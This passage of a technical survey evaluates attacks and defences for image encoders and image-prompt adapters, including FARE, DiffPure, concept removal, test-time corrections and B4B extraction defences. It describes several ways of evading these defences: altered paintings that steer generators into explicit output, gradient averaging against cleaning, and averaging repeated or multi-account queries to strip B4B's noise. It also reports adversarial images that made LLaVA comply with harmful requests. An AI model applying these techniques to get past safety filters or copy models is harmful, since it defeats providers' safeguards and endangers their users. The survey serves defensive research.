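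Transfer to other encoders is largely untested. When the owner's noise targeted one encoder, the similarity on the other was 0.29 for faces and 0.51 for artworks. But both face encoders are versions of ArcFace, and the two artwork encoders are different layers of CLIP. An imitator who switched to an unrelated encoder would probably do better.

### How strong is the password?

Jia and colleagues also consider an imitator who has obtained the decryptor and guesses passwords. They count a guess as successful if the decrypted embedding has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. Random passwords succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time for faces and 5 per cent for artworks. The researchers describe the effect on security as only slight.

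That conclusion holds for someone who guesses once. If each guess succeeds with probability q and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one success in n guesses is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Pictures | Success per guess | Guesses for an even chance | Guesses for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.5% | 46 | 199 |
| Artworks | 5% | 14 | 59 |

One in twenty random passwords unlocks the picture, even though each password is a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers. A two-digit PIN is harder to guess, at 1 per cent per attempt. Each guess takes one pass through a small network, so the imitator can easily make 200 guesses on their own computer. A provider could limit attempts by keeping the decryptor on its servers, but this threat model assumes that the imitator already has it.

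The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the imitator can recognise a successful decryption. This is easy to do by looking at the generated picture, because the protected picture still looks like the person or the painting. Software could also compare each decrypted embedding with the embedding of a compressed copy of the protected picture, since compression partly restores the original embedding.

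It is less certain that guesses succeed independently of one another. Perhaps 5 per cent of paintings open with any password and the rest with none, in which case further guesses would not help. The published rates can't distinguish this from the independent case. The sample is also small. If the researchers made one guess for each of the 200 test faces, 1.5 per cent means three successes. A proper test would involve thousands of guesses per picture and report how many pictures eventually open. It should also use a lower threshold alongside 0.8, because adapters can follow an embedding that matches less closely.

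### What a test with a learned decryptor would need

Jia and colleagues tested image processing and password guessing, but not an imitator who trains a substitute for the decryptor, much as the attackers in the previous section train copies of hidden components. Such a network R would try to recover the original embedding without any password:

R(f(x′)) ≈ f(x)

With the encryptor, the imitator could easily make training pairs for R by encrypting the embeddings of public portraits with random passwords. Without it, the imitator would need pictures that exist in both protected and unprotected versions, perhaps because the owner posted some of them before using the tool.

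A convincing test would state which of these the imitator has, and how many pairs. It would keep the people, paintings and passwords in the test separate from those in training. It would start from real protected pictures instead of exact encrypted embeddings, and judge the generated pictures as well as the similarity scores. It would also need a baseline, because compression alone recovers a similarity of 0.37 to 0.69. The test should cover both owners who use one password for all their pictures and owners who choose a new one for each picture.

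Reusing a password could weaken the protection a great deal. Different paintings encrypted with the same password had an average similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.04 for faces. A shared password therefore leaves a common pattern in the encrypted paintings, and a few known pairs might be enough to learn it. If every picture had a new random password, a sound cipher would leave R nothing to learn, but Adapter Shield's training only lowers average cosine similarities, which is a much weaker guarantee.

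Radiya-Dixit and colleagues anticipated part of this idea in 2021, suggesting that secret randomness for each user might stop a company from training against everyone's noise at once. But they said that how to design such a scheme was an open problem, and that a company could still defeat it by waiting for a better encoder. The same limit applies to Adapter Shield. The password controls who can decrypt the embedding, but only the noise keeps everyone else out, so an imitator who can remove the noise doesn't need the password.

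### A mark that the service checks

If protective noise can't reliably survive cleaning, a service could refuse cleaned pictures. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (Li, Zong and colleagues, 2025) combines the noise with a fragile authorisation mark, a hidden message that cleaning destroys. The service checks the mark before generating anything.

The method divides the picture into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and expresses each block as a set of frequencies, as JPEG does with smaller blocks. To keep the mark and the noise from disturbing each other, a secret random mask assigns half of the frequency values to each. Every pixel depends on all the frequencies in its block, so the imitator cannot remove the noise from the pixels without also damaging the mark.

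Li and colleagues report 100 per cent protection when the imitator compresses, resizes or cleans the pictures, but they count every refusal by the service as a success. If the imitator submits several photographs, the service can refuse the whole request because of one damaged mark. If the imitator leaves the pictures unaltered, the marks stay intact and protection depends on the noise. The generated faces then still had similarities of 0.40 to 0.46 to the real people on one dataset. All of these tests used fine-tuning, mostly with DreamBooth, and none used an adapter.

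The mask works as a secret key (see the later section on withholding components). An imitator who knew only the mask or only the block size damaged the mark and was refused. One who knew both could remove the noise around the mark, and the protection rate fell to 33 per cent. There are about 2⁷⁸⁶⁴¹⁴ possible masks, so guessing the right one is hopeless. The mask is far harder to guess than Adapter Shield's password, and it stays with the provider instead of going to every licensed user. But if the provider uses one mask for everyone, a single leak exposes every picture that carries the mark.

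Deciding which pictures to accept is harder. A photograph that never carried a mark would also fail the check, because the decoder would read nearly random bits from it. The service would therefore have to mark its customers' own photographs before use, without adding the noise that spoils the output. An imitator could then clean someone else's portrait and present it as their own, unless the service verified who is in the picture. Ordinary compression by a website would also destroy the mark, so the service would refuse people who have done nothing wrong.

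The check also requires the provider's cooperation, but providers have a reason to clean every upload, which would remove an owner's protective noise. Cleaning is one defence against the altered paintings of the three-party attack, described in the next section. An imitator who runs a generator at home faces no check. Li and colleagues accept this limit and argue that the computing power required will deter many people. Their argument is reasonable for fine-tuning but weaker for adapters, which need only one photograph and no training.

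## Filters, concept removal and robust encoders

A provider can defend against the three-party attack by acting on the uploaded picture, the encoder, the generator or the finished output. Defences near the output are the easiest to add but the least able to give the user the picture they asked for, so this section starts there and works back towards the upload.

### Filters on the output and on the embedding

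An output filter classifies each finished picture and blocks those it labels unsafe. NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which Chen and colleagues used to measure their attack, can both serve as output filters, although both miss some unsafe pictures. Even a perfect filter would leave the user without a picture whenever it blocked one. On Kolors's website, for example, the user sees only a message that the process failed.

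A provider can also check the picture's embedding before generating anything. Chen and colleagues compared the embeddings of paintings with CLIP's text embedding of the word "Nudity". For the encoder behind Stable Diffusion 1.5's global adapter, the average cosine similarity was 0.169 for unaltered paintings and 0.296 for altered ones. The values varied little within each group, so a threshold between the two averages would separate the groups almost perfectly. The gap was narrower for SDXL's global adapter, where the averages were 0.340 for unaltered paintings and 0.391 for altered ones. If the values follow a bell curve, the best threshold for that adapter would refuse about 2 per cent of unaltered paintings and miss about 2 per cent of altered ones.

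A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent is high for a public service. If one upload in 1,000 were altered, the filter would refuse about 20 ordinary pictures for every altered one it caught. The estimate is also rough, because Chen and colleagues used few paintings and did not test the filter against an attacker who plans for it. The provider also has to list every unwanted concept in advance. For example, a check for nudity does not catch the frightening comic face that Chen and colleagues used as a target in their face tests.

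An embedding filter has one advantage over an output filter, which is that it acts before the generator produces anything. The service could tell the user that the file looks altered and suggest finding another copy, which would give the user less reason to blame the provider.

### Removing a concept from the generator

Concept removal tries to stop the generator from drawing unsafe content at all. Chen and colleagues tested five methods:

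- A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so that each denoising step moves away from the words in it.
- SLD also steers away from unsafe content described in words, at a strength that the provider chooses.
- SAFREE adjusts how the text prompt guides the generator.
- ESD-u retrains the denoising network outside its cross-attention layers, so that the change should hold for any prompt.
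- SafeGen retrains the self-attention layers, which relate parts of a picture to one another, so that explicit content comes out blurred.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a global adapter, the negative prompt, SLD and ESD-u all reduced the share of unsafe outputs. SLD reduced it most, but its stronger settings made the generator follow ordinary image prompts less closely. Except at SLD's strongest setting, the share of unsafe outputs rose markedly with the weight factor. With ESD-u, altered paintings produced unsafe output nearly 80 per cent of the time, whereas an attack through the text prompt had reached at most 39.8 per cent.

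Methods that work through text weaken as the weight factor rises, because the text then matters less. ESD-u does not depend on the text in this way. Chen and colleagues conclude that ESD-u never fully removed the concept, and that the image prompt gave access to what was left.

The tests used SafeGen on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SAFREE on SDXL, both with global adapters. The table's flagged columns give the percentage flagged for altered paintings, first by the safety checker and then by NudeNet. The similarity columns compare the output with the original painting, first when the user uploads the altered copy and then when they upload the original.

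| Weight factor | SafeGen, flagged | SafeGen, similarity | SAFREE, flagged | SAFREE, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47.3 / 17.7 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 0.49 / 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 83.4 / 18.2 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 2.7 / 2.6 | 0.51 / 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 95.9 / 17.2 | 0.52 / 0.80 | 34.9 / 13.1 | 0.52 / 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 95.7 / 16.6 | 0.52 / 0.83 | 63.8 / 22.5 | 0.53 / 0.81 |

SAFREE worked well at a weight of 0.50, where the checker flagged 41.8 per cent of the undefended system's outputs, but at full weight it still let most of the attack through. The two detectors give different results for SafeGen because blurring hides the details that NudeNet detects, while the checker classifies the whole picture. Some of the blurred pictures still showed a recognisable body, so NudeNet's figures overstate how well SafeGen works. The checker's figures may understate it, because the checker tends to flag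 abstract pictures.

Several other methods retrain the cross-attention layers. Chen and colleagues did not test these, because an adapter also changes those layers, so the test would no longer measure the defence as its developers built it. There is therefore no published result for a provider who combines such a method with an adapter.

### Why a wrong embedding cannot give the right picture

With an altered painting, the output's similarity to the original stayed between 0.49 and 0.53 at every weight, even where SAFREE blocked nearly all unsafe content. In those cases, the user got a harmless picture that had little to do with the painting, a failure that appears in the similarity columns but not in the flagged columns.

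Chen and colleagues argue that any defence placed after the encoder has this limitation. Write G_d for a generator with such a defence. If the attack matches the target's embedding exactly, then

f(x′) = f(x*), so G_d(P(f(x′))) = G_d(P(f(x*)))

for the same text and starting noise. The defended generator has to treat the harmless-looking painting and the unsafe target alike. It can refuse both or draw something bland for both, but it has no information from which to reconstruct the painting.

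Real attacks don't match the target embedding exactly, so the altered picture's embedding may still hold traces of the original. A network trained to recover those traces might restore part of the original, though nobody appears to have tried this with an adapter. Generators that also receive the picture by a second route, such as an autoencoder, keep information that the altered embedding has lost. In a system with only a CLIP adapter, the reliable way to help the user is to correct the embedding, either by changing the picture before it reaches the encoder or by changing the encoder.

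### Cleaning the picture before encoding

Diffusion-based cleaning adds random noise to the uploaded picture, then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise masks the attacker's small changes, and the model fills in what an ordinary picture would contain. If this works, the encoder receives something close to the original painting and the user gets the requested style. A provider may have to choose its cleaning method before the attacker makes the picture, unlike an imitator who cleans protective noise off a finished picture.

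Chen and colleagues tested DiffPure, a cleaning method. Against an ordinary attack, it seemed about as effective as FARE, the robust encoder described below. But DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so a gradient computed through one run partly reflects that run's noise. An attacker who follows that gradient may fail because it is inaccurate, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

The remedy is to average over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. Writing c(x′, ηₖ) for the picture after cleaning with random noise ηₖ, the attacker uses

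ḡ = (1/16) Σₖ ∇D(f(c(x′, ηₖ)), f(x*))

If the errors in the 16 gradients are independent, averaging the gradients reduces the typical error to a quarter of its usual size. Under attack with these averaged gradients, DiffPure did clearly worse than FARE. Even this test may overstate DiffPure's robustness, since Chen and colleagues describe evaluating diffusion-based cleaning accurately as an open problem.

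Adding noise without removing it can also help. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added noise to the input pictures of LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. This raised the average cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean pictures from 0.53 to 0.71, with little loss on clean pictures. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. The improvement held against an attack with averaged gradients, but Malik, Naseer and Khan report that it does not hold against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. They recommend noise only when the attacker does not know how the service processes its inputs.

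### How FARE trains a robust encoder

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, a way to make the encoder itself resist altered pictures. The method starts with a copy of CLIP's image encoder and continues its training. With f for the original encoder and r for the robust copy, the loss for a picture x is

L(x) = max ‖r(z) − f(x)‖² over all z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

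At each training step, ten steps of projected gradient descent search for the altered picture z whose embedding is furthest from the original encoder's embedding of x. Training then adjusts r to move the embedding of z back toward that original embedding. An altered picture of an armchair should therefore get the embedding that CLIP gave the unaltered picture.

Using the original embedding as the goal means that the rest of the system can stay unchanged. An older method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to classify altered pictures into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its loss depends on a fixed list of category names and ignores the length of the embedding, so it can distort features that other systems need. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping the embedding close to the original also preserves its relation to text:

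|cos(r(x), v) − cos(f(x), v)| ≤ (2/‖f(x)‖) · ‖r(x) − f(x)‖

where v is any text embedding. If f(x) has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, no cosine similarity to a text can change by more than 0.1.

FARE needs no labels, and its two training passes through ImageNet took about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP. Training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 lowered average accuracy on clean images from 73.1 to 61.1 per cent across 13 other datasets, but raised accuracy under attacks of the same size from zero to 32.4 per cent.

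In a more realistic test, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as false financial advice. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder, even at 2/255, and in none of 150 with FARE at 4/255, though the true success rate with FARE could still be up to about 2 per cent. The attacks ran for 10,000 steps because 500-step attacks had succeeded much less often and would have made the models look safer.

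### FARE behind an image-prompt adapter

Chen and colleagues used FARE to fine-tune ViT-H-14, the most common encoder in their tests, again with a training budget of 4/255. They put the fine-tuned encoder into existing systems without retraining the adapters. The table shows the percentage of outputs that the safety checker flagged for the cosine version of the attack at full weight.

| System | Ordinary encoder, unaltered picture | Ordinary encoder, altered picture | FARE, unaltered picture | FARE, altered picture |
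|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, grid | 7.0 | 94.6 | 12.5 | 33.8 |
| SDXL, grid | 3.6 | 95.8 | 7.3 | 26.9 |
| IDM-VTON, virtual try-on | 5.4 | 83.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with FARE, 33.8 per cent of outputs for altered paintings were still flagged. The rate for unaltered paintings was more than a third as high, at 12.5 per cent. It was 7.0 per cent without FARE, so the new encoder adds some false alarms or makes some outputs worse. NudeNet flagged only 4.1 per cent of outputs for altered paintings and 2.9 per cent for unaltered ones. The attack still affected the output but seldom produced the explicit content the attacker wanted.

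Users also got most of what they had asked for. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the output's similarity to the original painting was 0.66 with an altered copy and 0.73 with the unaltered one. For virtual try-on, Chen and colleagues compared the results with the undefended system's output for unaltered garments and found a similarity of 0.94 for altered garments and 0.98 for unaltered ones. These results fit the argument about embeddings, since FARE corrects the mistake where it arises. They are also somewhat surprising for grid adapters, which read CLIP's patch features, because FARE's loss covers only the final embedding.

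Generated faces resembled the unaltered originals less, with similarity falling from 0.41 to 0.29 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.35 to 0.19 on SDXL. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is ImageNet, which contains few faces. Because FARE needs no labels, a provider could add portraits to the training images. It could also retrain the adapter on the new encoder. No published work has tested either remedy.

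Part of the apparent protection for faces also comes from this loss of quality, because the encoder describes faces less precisely. FARE reduced the attack's similarity to the target face from 0.61 to 0.10 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. But when Chen and colleagues submitted the target face directly, the similarity also fell, from 0.58 to 0.31.

All these results depend on whether the attack was aimed at the new encoder. Chen and colleagues do not state outright that they remade the altered pictures on the FARE version, but their threat model implies that they did, because it gives the attacker every public encoder in the service. The results also suggest this. When Schlarmann and colleagues took pictures made on ordinary CLIP and gave them to LLaVA with a FARE encoder, the alterations had essentially no effect. The captions scored 105.3, compared with 102.4 for unaltered pictures in a larger sample.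 Chen and colleagues' pictures still nearly tripled the share of flagged outputs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The comparison isn't conclusive, because their standard budget of 8/255 was twice that of Schlarmann and colleagues. A provider should repeat the test on its own robust encoder before relying on these figures.

### Encoders trained on altered pictures from the start

FARE has to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings, which limits how robust it can become. Malik, Naseer and Khan tested encoders without that restriction. One of them, AdvXLCLIP, was trained much like CLIP, on images and text from the web, but with adversarially altered images throughout. Its embeddings differ from CLIP's, so Malik, Naseer and Khan trained LLaVA to work with it.

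The resulting models were attacked at 8/255 in two tests. The first used a single attack of 100 steps. The second combined several attacks, each aimed at a different correct answer, then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the pictures where these had failed. The table gives the average captioning score, then the percentage of questions about pictures answered correctly. The captioning score measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

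| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Single attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 / 54.5 | 5.1 / 12.5 | 1.1 / 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 / 48.5 | 39.0 / 25.9 | 13.0 / 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 / 51.9 | 64.1 / 32.5 | 41.6 / 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on altered pictures | 92.1 / 49.4 | 65.3 / 34.0 | 43.5 / 30.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L outperformed FARE both with and without an attack. It is the same size as the other encoders in the table, so its advantage does not come from a larger network. FARE's captioning score was two-thirds lower under the combined attack than under the single attack, with the same budget. Testing with only one kind of attack can therefore greatly overstate an encoder's robustness.

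Training the rest of the model on altered pictures added a little more robustness (last row), but only when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, the same training cut the captioning score on clean pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the combined attack still reduced performance to zero.

Switching an image generator to AdvXLCLIP would mean retraining the adapter, but that takes far less compute than training an encoder, and the AdvXLCLIP weights are public. This switch is the most promising untested defence for adapters, although published robust encoders also give attackers better surrogates for hidden encoders.

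### Test-time defences and attackers who know about them

Some defences correct each picture or embedding as it arrives instead of retraining the encoder. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) call these defences training-free when they change no model parameters. They compared several defences on nine picture collections, using CLIP as the classifier and an attack budget of 1/255. FARE averaged 46.6 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and 17.8 per cent under attack. COLA, a training-free method that realigns a picture's embedding with the texts for the possible categories, averaged 62.0 per cent on clean pictures and 46.2 per cent under attack. Fu and Zhang conclude that training-free methods have more potential than adversarial fine-tuning.

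The usual way of testing these methods undermines that conclusion. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* introduced TTC, a defence that searches for a small counter-change to push the picture's embedding away from where the attack left it. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) explains that tests of TTC and similar methods compute the attack on undefended CLIP and add the defence afterwards. *FPT-Noise* (2025) also assumes that the attacker does not know about the defence. Under that assumption, its method raised accuracy under attack by 52.41 percentage points at 1/255 and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 1.12 points.

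Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, developed one of the strongest methods under these conditions. It adds weak and then strong noise to the picture and measures how far the embedding e moves each time, d_low and d_high. The ratio

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

tends to be larger for attacked pictures, and the method uses more noise in its correction when r is large. It averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies to get ē, and replaces e with

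e + 2(ē − e)

so the embedding moves through the average and an equal distance beyond it. A second measure, based on how much the predicted category changes when the picture is slightly distorted, helps decide whether to correct the picture at all.

The table shows average accuracy on 12 image datasets. AOM is an older method that also moves embeddings towards an average over noisy copies, but it applies the same rule to every image.

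| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 54.4 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

Two of these results cannot measure true robustness. AOM was more accurate under attack at 1/255 than on clean pictures, but a proper attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. ReACT-CLIP was more accurate at 4/255 than at 1/255, even though every change that fits within 1/255 also fits within 4/255. Its true accuracy at the larger budgets can therefore be no higher than 58.5 per cent, and could be much lower. The figures show how the defence performs against attackers who target CLIP without knowing what the service has added to it.

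Kerckhoffs's principle calls for adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, for example by computing gradients through it. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) acknowledges that such attacks have defeated earlier test-time defences. FARE's low figures in the table are therefore harder to compare with the others than they look, because its defence is inside the encoder and an attack computed on that encoder already takes the whole defence into account.

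*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an adaptive test. Its method edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong signal in a chosen direction, then corrects only images whose signal exceeds a threshold. Across 16 image datasets, with a perturbation limit of 1/255, the method raised average accuracy under attack from 1.0 to 52.3 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 63.6 to 61.1 per cent. When the attack also tried to keep the signal weak, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6 to 27.2 per cent. Undefended CLIP scored close to zero on ImageNet under attack, so the method kept a good part of its benefit. However, the adaptive attack's objective covered only the edited encoder and the detector, and an attack that also covered the correction step could do more damage.

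The same study suggests that success in classification may not carry over to richer tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested their defence on LLaVA's captions against M-Attack and FOA-Attack, two of the transfer attacks used on closed vision-language models, at 16/255. With unattacked captions scored at 100, the defence raised the score from 21.1 to 24.6 for M-Attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 for FOA-Attack. A classifier only has to place a picture nearer to the right category than to the others, while a caption or a generated picture depends on much more of the embedding. An adapter is likely to behave more like a captioner, so providers should be wary of choosing a test-time defence by its classification results.

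### Outside the trained budget

Adversarial training protects best against changes like those seen in training, and protects less as the changes grow. In Schlarmann and colleagues' classification tests, an encoder trained at 2/255 kept 43.1 per cent accuracy under attack at 2/255 but only 20.5 per cent at 4/255. Training at 4/255 raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 32.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about six percentage points. Because nearly all of a provider's customers upload ordinary pictures, that loss may outweigh the added protection.

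The decline can be steeper when the attacker wants a specific output. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that FARE partly resisted attempts to make LLaVA produce a chosen caption at 4/255, but most succeeded again at 8/255. Making LLaVA comply with harmful requests was harder. Schlarmann and colleagues tested attack images with 40 such requests. With FARE, LLaVA complied with 13 without an attack, 16 at 32/255 and 23 at 64/255. They caution that better attacks might succeed more often.

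Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an encoder trained at 4/255 removes most but not all of the danger from paintings altered at 8/255. The 8/255 budget does not cover every unnoticeable change. A slight colour shift across a whole painting can exceed 8/255 at every pixel and still look like a normal difference between two photographs of the same work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training may fail against kinds of change it did not include, and they consider this an open problem that must be solved before providers can depend on such encoders.

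## Withholding components and limiting what an interface reveals

No published encoder resists every input change that people fail to notice, so a provider may prefer to deny attackers the weights, embeddings or queries they need. Each restriction relies on an assumption about what the attacker lacks. Even when that assumption is correct, the restriction may protect little if the attacker can get useful gradients some other way.

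### Closed encoders and private fine-tuning

If the encoder is closed, an attacker cannot compute its exact gradients, run projected gradient descent on it, or check offline whether an altered picture has reached its target. The attacker can still use public encoders as stand-ins, and Chen and colleagues concluded from their mismatched-encoder test that a closed encoder alone is not reliable protection. Someone also has to train the private encoder, so the provider loses the main saving that public encoders offer.

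A provider can withhold components more cheaply by fine-tuning a public model and keeping the new weights private. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) set out the matching threat model, in which the attacker has the public base model but not the fine-tuned weights. The protection depends largely on which layers the provider trains. If the public encoder stays frozen and only the layers after it are private, this hinders the attacker very little. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, tested this case with ten small public encoders and with classifiers that the attacker never saw. They trained a network to alter any image so that its features matched those of a chosen target. When the attacker and the classifier used different datasets, the classifier put the altered images in the target's class 61 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the datasets.

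Training the encoder itself gives more protection, but how much is uncertain. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studied networks that process brain-wave recordings and found that attacks made on a public encoder could still work against private models adapted from it, without querying them. This agrees with the evidence on close relatives of CLIP, though brain-wave networks are only loosely comparable.

In both cases, outside researchers can study the public parent model but can't confirm that their findings apply to the deployed version.

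### Interfaces without embeddings, and query limits

If a service returns only pictures or text, an attacker trying to copy its model cannot get clean training data and also pays more for each query. Chen and colleagues report that Kolors charged 3 cents per picture. At that price, 250,000 queries would cost $7,500, compared with $250 for the same number of embeddings at $1 per thousand.

A model's outputs still reveal something about its hidden components. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes how to infer from a closed vision-language model's answers how it resizes images and divides them into patches. Preparing images to match this pipeline made attacks transfer more effectively from surrogate models. Hiding embeddings blocks the easiest kind of copying but still allows transfer attacks. It also prevents customers from building search or classification tools on the encoder, and researchers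 from measuring how far an alteration moves an embedding.

Query limits slow down model copying but do not prevent it. At 1,000 queries a day, 250,000 queries take 250 days from one account and 25 days from ten. At the same rate, an honest customer with a million photographs to index would need almost three years. The limit has no effect on an attacker who uses public surrogate models and never queries the service.

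### How B4B degrades answers

Companies that sell embeddings cannot withhold them, so they need a way to treat copiers differently from customers. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides defenses into prevention, which makes outputs less useful for training a copy, and detection or verification, which does not change them. The simplest form of prevention adds the same amount of noise to every output, but this harms customers as much as copiers. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding more noise as a user's queries cover more of the embedding space.

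The idea relies on a difference in what people ask for. A customer who sorts photographs of clothing gets embeddings that crowd into a small region, while a copier needs examples from everywhere. B4B measures this by dividing the embedding space into 4,096 buckets, with a hashing method that tends to put nearby embeddings in the same bucket. Twelve random planes can do this, for example, because recording the side of each plane on which an embedding lies gives 2¹² combinations. If c is the share of buckets that a user has filled, the noise has standard deviation

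σ(c) = λ · [exp(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1]

with λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8. The noise is about 0.0002 when 30 per cent of the buckets are full, 0.03 at 60 per cent and 1 at 80 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues chose these settings because their four test tasks filled less than 30 per cent of the buckets after 50,000 queries, whereas about 100,000 varied pictures from ImageNet filled 80 per cent. Classifiers built on the embeddings did no better than guessing once the noise reached about 0.5.

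The table shows classifier accuracy on CIFAR-10. The customer's classifier uses the service's embeddings directly, and each copier's classifier uses the copied encoder. LAION is a large collection of pictures from the web.

| User | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | The whole task | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Copier using ImageNet | 50,000 | 65.2 | 35.7 |
| Copier using ImageNet | 100,000 | 68.1 | 12.0 |
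| Copier using LAION | 100,000 | 64.9 | 41.0 |
| Copier with two accounts | 2 × 50,000 | – | 39.6 |
| Copier with six accounts | 6 × 16,700 | – | 26.6 |

With B4B, an attacker using a single account made a worse copy with 100,000 queries than with 50,000, because the later answers were mostly noise. The effect was weaker on photographs of clothing, where the score of the copy made with 100,000 ImageNet queries fell only from 89.0 to 69.6 per cent.

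The honest customers in this test each had one narrow task. A stock-photo agency that indexes pictures of everything would fill the buckets much as a copier does, and so would a researcher who tests the encoder on many subjects. An attacker also may not need to copy the whole encoder. Someone who wants to alter paintings towards one kind of target only needs a copy that is faithful for those pictures, and querying just those could look like ordinary use. Dubiński and colleagues measured the copies' accuracy on tasks, which is a poor guide to how useful the copies are for making adversarial images, so their results don't show how well B4B prevents this narrower attack.

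### Several accounts

A copier can keep each account's coverage low by splitting queries across accounts, for instance with animals on one and buildings on another. To counter this, B4B applies a different secret transformation to each account's embeddings, such as an affine transformation that turns an embedding r into Ar + b. The copier then has to convert the embeddings from all the accounts to a common form before using them together.

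In the test, the copier sent the same 10,000 pictures through both accounts and used the paired answers to learn the conversion. The copy reached 39.6 per cent accuracy with two accounts, compared with 12.0 per cent when one account sent the same total number of queries. Using more accounts gave worse copies, and Dubiński and colleagues report that ten accounts left no usable data. That result follows from the fixed total of 100,000 queries, because ten accounts sending 10,000 shared pictures each use up the whole total. With 400,000 queries, 20 accounts could each send 10,000 shared pictures and 10,000 new ones. This would cost $400 at $1 per thousand queries, though errors in the conversion would still harm the copy.

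The affine transformation is also weak without the noise. Each embedding had 2,048 numbers, so 2,049 sufficiently varied shared pictures would determine the conversion between two accounts exactly. A binary transformation, which replaces the embedding with a string of bits, was the hardest to convert but lowered the honest customer's accuracy to 88.8 per cent.

A linear classifier can adapt to any invertible affine transformation, which explains why accuracy hardly changed in the tests. But these transformations generally change the cosine similarities between embeddings, so a customer who uses the embeddings for search could get different rankings. Two companies also couldn't compare embeddings from their separate accounts.

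*ADAGE* (2025) extended monitoring and per-account transformations to graph neural networks, which analyse linked items such as the members of a social network. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) argues that ADAGE leaves early queries unprotected because it needs a history of queries before it reacts. B4B has the same weakness because its first answers to every new account are almost exact.

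### Removing the noise

Attackers can also try to reverse defences that degrade a service's embeddings. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained 128 encoders of their own and applied known defences to the outputs, namely rounding, adding random noise, and keeping only the largest entries of each embedding. They then trained one set of networks to recognise which defence a service uses, and another to turn the degraded embeddings back into clean ones.

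Cleaning produced its largest gain on handwritten digits, against rounding and noise combined, where it raised a copy's accuracy from 71.2 to 95.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with noise alone, it raised the accuracy of copies made with the StolenEncoder method from 62.3 to 78.6 per cent. The gains were usually smaller when the cleaning networks had not been trained on the defence. For example, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 61.8 to 69.1 per cent when the service kept only the largest entries. Preparing the cleaning networks took four to nine hours per dataset on two consumer graphics cards, and an attacker can reuse the networks on other services.

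Ren and colleagues did not test B4B, whose noise varies with each user's history, but a simpler attack might work against it. If the service draws new noise for each answer, sending the same picture 16 times and averaging the embeddings cuts the typical error to a quarter without filling a new bucket. The provider could return a stored answer for repeated pictures, but slightly cropped versions would get around that and would often fall in the same bucket. More noise would make averaging harder, but *Let Them Steal* (2026) notes that with all defences of this kind, stronger changes to the output also harm honest users.

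### Detecting copying in the traffic

Detection leaves the answers unchanged and looks for suspicious groups of queries. *D-ADD* (2025) examines at most 64 recent queries from an account at a time, and estimates that someone copying the model would need thousands of accounts to avoid detection. At 64 queries per account, for example, sending 250,000 queries would take about 3,900 accounts. The estimate assumes that the detector can recognise copying within 64 queries, and *D-ADD* describes telling malicious queries from honest ones as a challenge in practice.

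Pooling the traffic of many accounts makes spreading the queries less useful. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, did this for text queries to language models. They compared the embeddings of 1,500 incoming queries, X, with those of past honest queries, Y, using

MMD²(X, Y) = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

where k is high for similar queries and low for different ones. If both groups come from the same kind of traffic, the three terms roughly cancel. If the averages within the groups are both 0.30 but the average between them is 0.25, the result is 0.10, a sign that the traffic has changed.

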